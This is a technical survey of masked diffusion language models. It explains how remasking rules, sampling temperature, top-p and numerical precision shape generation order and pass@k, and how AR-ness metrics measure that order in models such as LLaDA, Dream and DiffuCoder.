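# Sampling temperature, generation order and pass@k in diffusion language models

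## How diffusion language models generate text and how they are tested

A diffusion language model generates a passage of text by starting from noise across the whole passage and cleaning it up over a series of steps. Most language models instead write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, in reading order. In August 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) still described modern language models as "by and large" of this kind. Diffusion models attract interest mainly because they can write many tokens at once, which lets them run fast. They also do not have to write in reading order.

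Sampling temperature controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. In a diffusion model, it can also change where in the answer the model writes next, so two attempts at a problem may differ in the order they are written as well as in their wording. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuCoder*, found that their model solved more programming problems within ten attempts at a high temperature than at a low one, and they read the gain as a sign of "potential capacity" that training could bring out. Later work has questioned how much the freedom to write in any order contributes to such gains, and how much training can build on them.

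### From a blank answer to a finished one

An autoregressive, or left-to-right, model treats the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens as a chain:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The model generates text by computing the first factor, picking a token, appending it and moving on to the next factor. A token can't depend on the tokens to its right, because the model hasn't generated them yet.

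A masked diffusion language model starts generating with a mask, a placeholder token, at every position in the answer. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA, the best-known model of this type, in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each training text, they drew a masking rate at random between 0 and 1, hid each token with that probability, and trained the network to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The training texts therefore ranged from nearly blank to nearly complete, as an answer does during generation.

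A diffusion language model generates text in a loop. The network takes the prompt and the current state of the answer and computes, for every masked position at once, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. This is one forward pass, and researchers measure the compute an attempt uses by counting forward passes (abbreviated in papers as NFE, for number of function evaluations). The sampler then picks a token for each masked position, and a remasking rule keeps some of those tokens and masks the rest again. The loop repeats until no masks remain. The user sets the number of positions in advance. If the answer is shorter, the model fills the remaining positions with end-of-text tokens, which the software removes.

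Suppose the prompt asks for the line of Python that returns the mean of a list `xs`, the answer has ten positions, and the sampler keeps the two surest predictions in each pass. An invented but typical run might go like this, with each group of underscores standing for one masked position:

```
start    ______ ___ _ __ _ _ ___ _ __ _
pass 1   return ___ _ __ _ _ ___ _ __ )
pass 2   return ___ _ xs _ _ ___ _ xs )
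pass 3   return ___ ( xs ) _ ___ _ xs )
pass 4   return ___ ( xs ) / ___ ( xs )
pass 5   return sum ( xs ) / len ( xs )
```

In the first pass the network predicts all ten tokens, but it gives a probability near 1 only to `return` and the last bracket, so the sampler keeps those two and discards the other eight guesses. The next passes use the tokens already kept as context. The two function names, which determine what the line computes, are filled in last, whereas a left-to-right model would have had to choose `sum` as its second token.

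The network predicts each position separately, so in the last pass it chooses `sum` and `len` without either choice taking account of the other, and it could produce `len(xs) / len(xs)` instead. Experiments on reasoning often avoid this problem by keeping only one token per pass. For example, *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 256 passes for answers of up to 256 tokens.

LLaDA's sampler never changes a token once it has kept it through one round of remasking. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts from random tokens instead of masks and can change a token it accepted earlier in the same 256-token stretch. Findings about generation order in masked models may not apply to it.

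### Remasking rules and block size

The generation order is the sequence in which the positions of the answer fill up, and the remasking rule largely determines it. In principle, as Nie and colleagues explain, the choice of what to mask again should be purely random, to match the random masking in training. In practice other rules often give better answers. Four matter here:

- **Random remasking** keeps positions drawn by lot.
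- **Low-confidence remasking** keeps a fixed number of predictions, those with the highest probability, and masks the rest again. The name refers to what the rule discards. It is the usual choice in the experiments.
- **Lowest entropy first** also favours sure predictions but looks at the whole spread of probabilities at a position, using the entropy $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$.
- **A confidence threshold** keeps every prediction whose probability exceeds some fixed value, so the sampler moves quickly through easy stretches and slowly through hard ones.

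Confidence and entropy usually rank positions the same way, but they can differ. For example, one position might have two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, while another has one token at 0.5 and fifty others at 0.01 each. A confidence rule ranks the two positions equally because their top probabilities are the same. An entropy rule fills in the first position before the second, because its entropy is about 0.7 rather than 2.6 (with natural logarithms).

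This literature calls generation arbitrary order, or free order, when it follows a rule that ignores position in the text. A rule based on confidence still produces a systematic order, because it puts off whatever is hard for the model. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Thinking Out of Order* with arithmetic problems of graded difficulty. They told LLaDA to state its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, and recorded the pass at which all the answer tokens were in place. Under low-confidence remasking, the answer was complete after about 10 passes for a simple sum, but only after about 203 of 256 for a nested formula, even though it was near the start of the text. When they forced the same model to write from left to right, the figures were 10 and 13.

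Most experiments also limit the order in which the model can fill positions. The sampler divides the answer into blocks of a fixed length, called the block size. It finishes each block before starting the next and applies the remasking rule only within the current block. At block size 1, the model writes strictly left to right, so experiments can compare this order with arbitrary order using the same weights. A common setting is a block size of 32 for a 256-token answer, which gives eight blocks generated from left to right. Results for "arbitrary order" therefore often come from a model that could choose its order only within each 32-token block.

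### Temperature and repeated attempts

Before a network's output becomes probabilities it is a list of raw scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Token temperature, written $T$, divides these scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 67% at $T = 1$, 99% at $T = 0.2$ and 62% at $T = 1.2$. As $T$ approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and researchers write $T = 0$ for greedy decoding, in which the sampler always picks the most likely token. Gong and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.2 and 1.2, while Ni and colleagues used 0.6 for their main results.

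Diffusion language models use the same temperature formula as left-to-right models, but in diffusion models random token draws can also affect the generation order. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines the confidence that a remasking rule compares as the probability of the token drawn, so an unlikely draw can affect which position the model fills next.

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) combined with low-confidence remasking is deterministic, so a second attempt repeats the first. At temperatures above zero, attempts vary, so making several becomes worthwhile. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts solves a problem, averaged over the problems in a test. Evaluators estimate it from more than $k$ attempts at each problem.

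Pass@k generally rises with $k$ because the model gets more attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem once in every ten attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 10% and its pass@10 is about 65%, even though the model has not changed. A useful comparison therefore holds $k$ fixed and varies a setting such as temperature or generation order. Even this comparison does not account for compute, because an attempt may take 256 forward passes under one remasking rule and far fewer under another.

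### The models and the tests

Diffusion language models are no longer only a research curiosity. The most capable of them, Mercury 3, which the company Inception released in October 2026, matches or beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, both built for speed, and writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*. The experiments on temperature and order use much smaller models with openly available weights, and mostly these:

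| Model | Parameters | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 8 billion | trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens of general text, code and mathematics |
| Dream-7B | 7 billion | derived from a left-to-right model |
| DiffuCoder-7B | 7 billion | specialised for code, with training on 130 billion tokens of it |

The difference in origin may affect any result that involves order. Yu and colleagues compared the models' accuracy when the prompt asked for the reasoning first and when it asked for the answer first. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the relative gap was about 67% for the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B and 46% for Dream. LLaDA's gap stayed under 15% on all three of their test sets. They suggest that Dream inherited some of its dependence on order from the model it came from. Three models are too few to settle this, but the possibility is a reason not to generalize from Dream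 to all diffusion models.

Papers on these models often use the same four benchmarks. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short Python functions, and a program checks each one by running it against test cases. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and MATH-500 of harder, competition-style problems. Both are graded by comparing the final answer with a known one, so an attempt with faulty reasoning still counts as solved if its answer is correct.

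These tests are old, and current models score close to the maximum on some of them. DiffusionGemma scores 96.3% on GSM8K and 94.5% on HumanEval. Researchers who build small diffusion models still rely on all four. In October, Mardani (2026) used them in *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* to test new models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models of that size can still improve, especially on MATH-500, where LLaDA reached only 45.1% even after Ni and colleagues had trained it further.

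### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

That further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For code and mathematics, a program can check the attempts and assign rewards, typically 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call each attempt during training a rollout.

The method most of this work uses is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It draws a group of rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the others:

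$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, it gets a score of about +2.6 and the seven failures get about −0.4 each. GRPO then adjusts the network to make the tokens of the successful rollout more probable and those of the failures less so, with limits on how far a single update can go. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. This is why people who train models care about pass@k. A problem that the model never solves in any rollout contributes nothing.

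GRPO is harder to apply to diffusion models because it requires the probability of each token in a rollout. A left-to-right model provides this directly, but Ni and colleagues point out that a model with free order could have generated the same text of $N$ tokens in as many as $N!$ orders. Researchers either approximate the probability or give up free order during training.

### Three meanings of latent capability

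A latent capability is an ability that does not appear in a model's default single answer. People easily confuse three versions of this idea, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In the weakest sense, a model can solve a problem if repeated sampling produces at least one correct solution in $k$ attempts. Pass@k measures this directly. The score depends on both the model and its sampler, so the same weights can give a different score under another temperature, remasking rule or block size.

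A stronger claim is that pass@k also limits what reinforcement learning can make reliable, turning occasional success into success at the first attempt. Ni and colleagues treat pass@k as an upper bound on this, reasoning that an algorithm can reinforce only the solutions that the model samples. Even if the bound holds, it can be loose. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its pass@1024 is about 64%, but a group of eight rollouts has only a 0.8% chance of containing a success, so the model would rarely learn anything from that problem during training.

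The broadest version is *what any training could produce*, including training on worked examples that the model could not have written itself. The DiffusionGemma team's model initially solved no Sudoku puzzles. After the team trained a small set of additional weights on solved puzzles, it solved 84.4%. We can't tell from the two accuracy figures how much of this ability was already in the network and how much came from the examples. The figures also aren't pass@k, so the model might have solved some puzzles before this training if given a few thousand attempts at each.

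## What raising the temperature does to token choice and to order

In a left-to-right model, temperature changes only which token the sampler picks at each position. An unlikely pick can change the rest of the answer, but every attempt still generates tokens in order from first to last.

Under random remasking, temperature does not affect the order in which masked diffusion language models fill positions. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models and Exploit Inaccurate Categorical Sampling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that in the original sampling procedure for these models, every masked position is equally likely to be filled next, whatever the network predicts. The network's probabilities determine only which token goes there. Temperature can therefore affect order only through a remasking rule that uses those probabilities, and the effect depends on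 which number the rule compares.

### How an unlikely draw delays a position

Low-confidence remasking keeps the predictions with the highest confidence in each pass. In LLaDA's public code, the sampler first draws one token at each masked position, using the token temperature $T$. The position's confidence is the probability that the network gave the drawn token before any adjustment for temperature. Olausson and colleagues give pseudocode for the same procedure, which they use in their experiments.

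Temperature is applied only when the sampler draws a token, but it also affects order because a position's confidence depends on the token drawn. If the sampler draws an unlikely token, the position gets a low confidence even if the network was nearly certain of a different one, and the sampler fills another position first. It discards the unlikely token and draws again for that position on the next pass.

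Suppose two positions are left to fill and the sampler keeps one token per pass. At position A, the network gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. At position B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Assume for now that the token at one position doesn't affect the probabilities at the other.

If the sampler draws A's common token, A has a confidence of 0.9, which is higher than anything B can get, so A goes first. If it draws A's rare token, A's 0.1 is lower than either of B's values, so B goes first. The chance that B goes first is therefore the chance of drawing A's rare token:

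$$P(\text{B first}) = \frac{0.1^{1/T}}{0.9^{1/T} + 0.1^{1/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + 9^{1/T}}$$

| Token temperature | B goes first | A ends up with its rare token (low-confidence remasking) | A ends up with its rare token (left to right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00002 | about 0 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

At a temperature of 0.2 the order is practically fixed. At 1.2, B goes first in about one attempt in seven.

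Low-confidence remasking, the rule that varies the order, also filters out rare tokens that left-to-right sampling would keep. A left-to-right sampler draws once at A and keeps the result, so at $T = 1$ the rare token appears in 10% of answers. Under low-confidence remasking, a sampler that draws the rare token at A discards it, fills B, and then draws again at A. The rare token appears in the answer only if it is drawn both times, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

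The result also holds without independence if the network's predictions are consistent with one another. When B goes first, its token becomes context for A and may make A's rare token more or less likely. The shifted probabilities average to the original 0.1, and the rare token still appears in 1% of answers overall.

The filter gets stricter when there are more unfilled positions. With two positions like B, the sampler has to draw A's rare token three times in a row, which happens in 0.1% of attempts. The filter mainly affects positions where the network is nearly certain. In the example with only A and B, B's less likely token keeps its full 40% share because B's draw never decides which position goes first. Two positions like B do filter each other, and the less likely token's share falls from 40% to 28% on average.

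The same temperature therefore gives different amounts of variety under different rules. Left-to-right generation puts A's rare token into one answer in ten at $T = 1$, but low-confidence remasking would need a temperature of about 2.85 to do the same. At that setting B is close to a 50/50 choice, and with a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens the sampler would often draw nonsense. Olausson and colleagues found that LLaDA gained little from repeated attempts at HumanEval when they combined low-confidence remasking with low token temperatures. They attribute this to the greedy choice of position, and the filter would also limit the gain.

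### Rules that use the whole distribution

Other samplers can compare numbers that don't depend on the drawn token. Dream's public sampler, *generation utils*, offers several rules. One compares the probability of the drawn token, roughly as LLaDA's does. Another compares the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position, and a third compares the entropy of the whole distribution. The page for Apple's *DiffuCoder 7B Instruct* credits Dream's generation code, and its example uses the entropy rule.

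Under the entropy rule, the sampler always fills A before B, because a 0.9/0.1 split has lower entropy than a 0.6/0.4 split at every temperature. It also keeps whatever token it draws at A, so the rare token appears in 10% of answers at $T = 1$, the same share as in left-to-right generation. The entropy rule therefore doesn't filter out rare tokens. It still puts off uncertain positions, though, which can reduce variety by letting later text determine what an uncertain word will be.

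Temperature can still change the order under this rule in two ways. The first is by flattening the token distributions. Dream's code divides the scores by the temperature before it computes the entropy, so a higher temperature raises the entropy at every position, but by different amounts. Take a position C where one token has a probability of 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each. At $T = 0.2$, the thirty alternatives have almost no probability. C's entropy is close to 0 and B's is 0.36, so C goes first. At $T = 1.2$, the alternatives together hold 47% of the probability. C's entropy is 2.27 and B's is 0.68, so B goes first.

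Raising the temperature also affects order by changing the context. The sampler is more likely to keep an unusual token, which changes the probabilities the network computes for everything still masked. If one attempt opens a Python function with `for` and another opens with `return`, different positions will be easy to fill next. This happens under any rule that orders positions by the network's probabilities, including LLaDA's.

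The difference between the two routes matters for pass@k, which rises when attempts at the same problem differ from one another. Flattening alone changes the order between temperatures but not between attempts at the same temperature. C goes before B in every attempt at 0.2, and B goes before C in every attempt at 1.2, so ten attempts at 1.2 would share the same order until their tokens diverged. With the entropy rule and no separate randomness in the choice of position, every attempt at a given problem and temperature fills the same position first, whereas LLaDA's rule can vary the order from the first pass.

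### Differences between implementations

Dream's option that compares the probability of the drawn token also differs from LLaDA's rule, because it uses the probability after the division by temperature. The two rules are identical at $T = 1$ but can rank the same draws differently at other temperatures. The table below applies four rules to the positions above. "Adjusted" means after the division by temperature, and the last row is a rule from a proof by Olausson and colleagues, discussed below.

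| Number the rule compares | B before A at T = 0.2, 1 and 1.2 | B before C at T = 0.2, 1 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability of the drawn token (LLaDA) | 0%, 10%, 14% | 0%, 30%, 47% |
| Adjusted probability of the drawn token (Dream option) | 0%, 10%, 14% | 0%, 30%, 78% |
| Entropy of the adjusted distribution (Dream option, DiffuCoder example) | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 100% |
| Highest adjusted probability | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

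Using original or adjusted confidence makes no difference for A and B, but it makes a large difference for B and C at temperature 1.2. Under both rules, the sampler draws C's most likely token 53% of the time. LLaDA's code gives that draw its original confidence of 0.7, which always puts C first. Dream's code gives it the adjusted confidence of 0.53, which is lower than the 0.58 that B gets when the sampler draws B's most likely token. Two papers could therefore both report "low-confidence remasking at temperature 1.2" and describe samplers that order the same text quite differently.

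Other models have adopted Dream's function, which divides the scores by the temperature before computing confidence. It appears in *DreamOn-v0-7B / generation_utils.py* and *CADD-Base-7B / generation_utils.py*. Dimple, a diffusion model that also takes images as input, uses a modified copy of Dream's code. Its version, *Dimple-7B / generation_utils.py*, adds a switch that computes confidence from the original probabilities. The switch is on by default, and a comment calls this setting "highly recommended". The code includes no explanation, but the setting has a practical benefit for samplers with a confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a position has two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. With original probabilities, the sampler keeps the more likely token whenever it draws it. With adjusted probabilities, that token drops to 0.88 at a temperature of 1.2,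 and the position has to wait. Raising the temperature would then also raise the number of forward passes per attempt.

The top-p setting in Dream's code can also affect order. At each position, it keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. The example in Apple's repository, *ml diffucoder*, uses a top-p of 0.95 with a temperature of 0.2 and the entropy rule. Dream's code applies top-p after the temperature and before it computes the entropy. If the most likely token's probability exceeds 0.95 after the temperature adjustment, the sampler discards all the others and the position's entropy becomes exactly 0.

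At a temperature of 0.2, top-p removes the less likely token at any two-way choice where the favourite's original probability is above about 64%. These positions all tie, and the order among them depends on how the software breaks ties. At 1.2, the favourite's original probability must be above about 97%, so far fewer positions tie. With these settings, the ties could cause part of any change in order between the two temperatures. An evaluator can check this by turning top-p off.

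### Whether temperature changes the order at all

Gong and colleagues report that raising DiffuCoder's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 makes its generation order more varied and less strictly left to right. Olausson and colleagues seem to contradict this when they write that adjusting the token temperature does not help preserve uncertainty at fork tokens, "since it does not change the unmasking order", citing their proof of Proposition 2.

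A fork token is a word at which several continuations with different outcomes are still plausible. The proof assumes that each fork has "anchors", which are other positions where the network is more certain and whose tokens, once filled in, reduce the uncertainty at the fork. Filling in the fork before its anchors would help preserve variety, but Proposition 2 shows that, under certain conditions, raising the token temperature cannot produce this order.

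Write the scores at a position in descending order as $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ and take the highest probability after the temperature adjustment as the position's confidence:

$$c(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(i)})/T}}$$

The confidence depends only on the gaps between the top score and the others. The proposition assumes that, for every rank $i$, the gap at each anchor is at least as large as the gap at the fork, and larger for at least one rank. At any temperature, each term in the anchor's sum is then no larger than the matching term in the fork's, and at least one is smaller, so the anchor has the higher confidence. If this holds in every state the sampler can reach, the sampler fills all the anchors before the fork at any temperature.

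The proof is sound, but it depends on two main conditions, one of which is the definition of confidence. A (the anchor) and B (the fork) satisfy the assumption about gaps, since A's top score leads by about 2.2 and B's by about 0.4. Under the proposition, A therefore goes first at every temperature, as in the last row of the table. Under LLaDA's rule, B still goes first in 10% of attempts at $T = 1$, because the rule bases confidence on the token drawn, which may not be the most likely one. Olausson and colleagues use this rule in their experiments, so the proposition doesn't strictly cover those experiments. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that token temperature won't affect the order unless it reverses the ranking of the confidences.

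The other condition is the assumption about gaps, which requires more than a higher confidence at $T = 1$. C has a higher top probability than B (0.7 against 0.6) and a larger lead over its runner-up. But C has thirty weak alternatives and B has only one, so the assumption fails from the third rank on. As the temperature rises, C's alternatives gain probability together, and B overtakes C at about $T = 1.13$, even with confidence defined as in the proposition. It is an open question how often real forks and anchors look like B and C. The paper's validation experiments test a different assumption, that a fork's entropy falls as other positions fill in.

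For forks, though, the practical conclusion probably holds even under LLaDA's rule. Suppose a fork like B has five anchors like A. The fork can go before all of them only if the sampler draws the rare token at all five in the same pass. That happens once in 100,000 attempts at $T = 1$ and about once in 20,000 at $T = 1.2$. The fork goes before at least one anchor in 11% of attempts at $T = 1$, but usually only before the last one, when most of the context is in place. Olausson and colleagues instead vary the order directly, with a separate position temperature.

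This is all consistent with what Gong and colleagues observed. Their scores for order cover all positions and measure how often the model fills the next position or one of the leftmost masked ones. If a higher temperature changed the order in which the model fills anchors but still left every fork until last, those scores would change and Proposition 2 would still be true. A less left-to-right order therefore doesn't show that the model makes its important choices earlier. Testing that would require recording the pass at which the model fills each fork at several token temperatures.

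The observation also doesn't show which route changed the order. Gong and colleagues say they used low-confidence remasking, but Apple's published examples use the entropy rule. If the experiments compared the probability of the drawn token, unlikely draws could have changed the order directly. If they used the entropy rule, the change must have come from flattening, context or ties, and only context would make the order differ between attempts at the same temperature.

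### Numerical precision and the effective temperature

The temperature a user sets may also differ from the one the sampler effectively applies. Zheng and colleagues found such a discrepancy in the public code for several earlier masked diffusion models, and it made the models' text look better than it was.

The cause was how the code drew random tokens. Many samplers use the Gumbel-max trick. For each token $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the code draws a uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, turns it into noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and picks the token with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$. With exact arithmetic, this picks token $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. An unlikely token is picked when its noise is very large.

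Computers can't represent every number just below 1. In 32-bit precision the largest available $u$ is $1 - 2^{-24}$, which limits the noise to about 16.6. In 64-bit precision the limit is about 36.7. The 32-bit limit matters only for events with probabilities around one in ten million, but the original sampling procedure involves such events because it takes many small steps, and at each step a position is by far most likely to stay masked. In the first of 10,000 equal steps, a token to which the network gives 0.1% has only a one in ten million chance of appearing.

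Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the distortion. It implies that the sampler picks this 0.1% token only about 55% as often as it should in that first step, but picks a 50% token more than 99% as often as it should. The distortion shifts probability from rare tokens to common ones, much as a lower temperature would.

To confirm the cause, they generated eight texts of 2,048 steps with each of three versions of the code. They measured generative perplexity, which is lower when a separate language model assigns the text a higher probability, and token entropy, which measures the variety of tokens in each text. Lower perplexity usually counts as better.

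| Sampling noise | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit, capped at the 32-bit limit | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Capping the 64-bit noise reproduced the 32-bit result, so the cap caused it, not some other effect of low precision. With the sampling corrected, the diffusion models' perplexity was around 100, while a comparable left-to-right model scored below 40. Earlier papers had reported that the diffusion models did better. Zheng and colleagues deliberately produced a similar trade-off between perplexity and variety by using accurate sampling with temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0.

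The cap also changed the order in which positions were filled. It lowers a position's chance of being filled more when the network spreads its probability over hundreds of rare tokens than when one token is clearly the most likely, so positions where the network is confident tend to fill first. The code was supposed to choose positions purely at random, but it slightly favoured confident ones even without a remasking rule that would do so.

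This error should have little effect on the experiments with LLaDA and Dream. Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem at 32 bits when a sampler fills in one token at a time and the draw does not include the option of staying masked. LLaDA's public code still draws its noise in 64-bit precision and cites their work as the reason.

Lower precision would be a more serious problem. Networks often run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. If a sampler also drew its noise in that format, the noise could not exceed about 5.5. By the same formula, a candidate with a 1% probability, competing against one at 99%, would come up only about 0.7% of the time. It's worth checking that two samplers draw their noise at the same precision before attributing a difference in variety to their remasking rules.

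## Measuring the order in which tokens are generated

To check whether a higher temperature has changed the generation order, an evaluator records the step at which the sampler fills each position and summarizes these steps as a number. Gong and colleagues introduced two such metrics with DiffuCoder, local and global AR-ness (AR for autoregressive). Both range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the order is closer to left to right.

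### Two scores for a single run

Suppose the sampler fills one position per step, and write $p_t$ for the position it fills at step $t$ of $T$. Local AR-ness is the share of steps that continue an unbroken run of next tokens:

$$\text{Local@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\,p_{t-i} = p_t - i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,k\,\right]$$

At $k = 1$, a step counts if it fills the position just to the right of the one filled before it. A larger $k$ requires a longer run, so the score can only stay level or fall as $k$ grows. (The formula in the DiffuCoder appendix is slightly looser and ignores the order among the $k$ earlier positions. At $k = 1$ the two versions agree.)

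Global AR-ness is the share of steps that fill one of the $k$ leftmost positions still masked:

$$\text{Global@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\,p_t \in \{m^{(1)}_{t-1}, \dots, m^{(k)}_{t-1}\}\,\right]$$

Here $m^{(1)}_{t-1} < m^{(2)}_{t-1} < \dots$ are the positions still masked just before step $t$. This score never decreases as $k$ grows.

Suppose a sampler fills a six-token answer in the order 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 5. At $k = 1$, the steps that fill 2, 3 and 5 count towards the local score. The first step has no predecessor and counts as a miss, so the local score is 3/6. Every step except the jump to position 6 counts towards the global score at $k = 1$, which is therefore 5/6. At $k = 3$, that jump also counts because only three positions were left, so the global score is 6/6.

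The scores differ because a jump costs the local score twice, once on leaving and once on returning, but costs the global score only once. Other orders separate them in other ways:

| Order of filling | Local, k = 1 | Global, k = 1 | Global, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 5 | 3/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3 | 4/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 0/6 | 3/6 | 6/6 |

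Generating the second half of the answer first barely lowers the local score, since each half is still filled from left to right. Swapping the order within each pair of neighbouring tokens lowers the score to zero, although every token is filled within one step of its turn in left-to-right order.

### AR-ness in DiffuCoder, Dream and LLaDA

Gong and colleagues measured both scores on 512-position answers generated in 512 steps with low-confidence remasking. The scores were below 1 but closer to 1 than to 0, so the models filled positions mostly, but not entirely, from left to right. A random order of 512 positions would score about 0.002 locally and 0.013 globally at $k = 1$.

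Models adapted from left-to-right ones scored higher than LLaDA, which Gong and colleagues attribute to dependencies inherited from the original training. Code had a lower and more variable global AR-ness than mathematics. They suggest that mathematical text needs to be computed in sequence, whereas programmers jump back and forth. But the comparison is confounded by the prompts, which contained eight worked examples for mathematics and none for code. The adapted models also differed, with Dream used for mathematics and an early version of DiffuCoder for code, so only LLaDA was tested on both subjects with the same weights.

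AR-ness also changed during DiffuCoder's training. In the first stage, increasing the training data from 65 billion to about 700 billion tokens raised AR-ness, while the HumanEval score fell from 39.0% to 31.1%. In the second stage, which used better data, the model came to generate tokens in a strongly left-to-right order during the first pass through the data. AR-ness then declined with further passes, as HumanEval rose from 66.5% to 67.1%. Instruction tuning followed the same pattern, with HumanEval rising from 67.1% after one pass to 72.0% after five. Lower AR-ness went with higher scores within each stage but not between stages, because the first-stage model had relatively low AR-ness and scored much lower.

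Global AR-ness fell again after reinforcement learning. However, Gong and colleagues measured it at the trained model's best temperature, which had risen from 0.2 to 0.3 or 0.4, so the higher temperature may account for part of the fall. They also point out that halving the number of steps cut the trained model's HumanEval score by about 20% at a temperature of 0.2, compared with about 30% before the training. This suggests that neighbouring tokens depended less on one another, which is related to generation order but is not a measurement of it.

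Temperature had a clear effect. On HumanEval, both scores fell substantially between 0.2 and 1.0, for the base model and the instruction-tuned one.

### Why the order stays close to left to right

In the first forward pass, when the whole answer is masked, the network's confidence is highest just after the prompt and drops quickly to the right. Gong and colleagues call this L-shaped pattern the entropy sink. A remasking rule that favours confident positions will therefore start at the left and keep extending the text already generated. They hypothesise that the pattern arises because positions next to known text get a stronger positional signal and closer context, but say this still needs verification.

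Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, propose a more specific cause, which they call positional uncertainty. A model may know what a program needs without knowing where it will go. For example, it may be clear early on that a function needs a final `return False`, but the exact position depends on how many tokens come before it. They measure this with two quantities. A token's aggregate mass is the sum of its probabilities over all masked positions, and its localization is the largest share of that mass at any one position:

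$$m(v) = \sum_{i\ \text{masked}} p_i(v), \qquad \text{LOC}(v) = \max_{i} \frac{p_i(v)}{m(v)}$$

If `return` has a probability of 0.3 at each of three positions, its mass is 0.9 and its localization is 1/3. A bracket with a probability of 0.9 at a single position has the same mass but a localization of 1. The sampler fills in the bracket first, although the network predicts with equal confidence that `return` belongs at one of the three positions.

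Kim and colleagues found that in DiffuCoder, Dream and LLaDA, the sampler left many tokens with high mass and low localization unfilled, while the tokens it filled tended to have lower mass and higher localization. This fits the entropy sink, since uncertainty about position should grow with distance from the prompt, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as the order of the training text. Kim and colleagues consider training order an incomplete explanation because many Python programs have no single natural order of writing.

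They also built a model that can insert new masks between existing tokens, so a token's final position can still change after the sampler fills it in. This model moved between unfinished parts of a program much more than Dream-Coder, the model they started from. On HumanEval, it scored lower than Dream-Coder with four attempts (78.7% against 81.3%) but higher with sixteen. The gain can't be attributed to generation order alone, because they also trained the new model on about 2.6 million more examples.

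Flaws in confidence rules may explain some of the order they produce. *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two biases in such rules, a "rigid boundary bias" and a "trivial token bias". Correcting for them improved results by more than 7% across seven benchmarks.

### How padding and blocks distort the scores

Gong and colleagues illustrate the effect of temperature with answers generated at 0.2 and 1.2. At 1.2, DiffuCoder generated the right-hand end of the answer first, including the padding tokens that determine the answer's length. It generated the key parts of the code late in the process.

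Padding can dominate global AR-ness. Suppose the code takes up 100 of 512 positions, the rest are padding, and the sampler fills each part strictly from left to right. The global score at $k = 1$ is 100% if the sampler fills the code first, but about 20% if it fills the padding first, even though it writes the code in the same order. The local score is above 99% either way. DiffuCoder's local score also fell as temperature rose, but padding filled in a scattered order could have caused that. An evaluator can check this by recomputing both scores without the padding.

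Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, saw a similar pattern in LLaDA2-flash, a model with 100 billion parameters. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of positions:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

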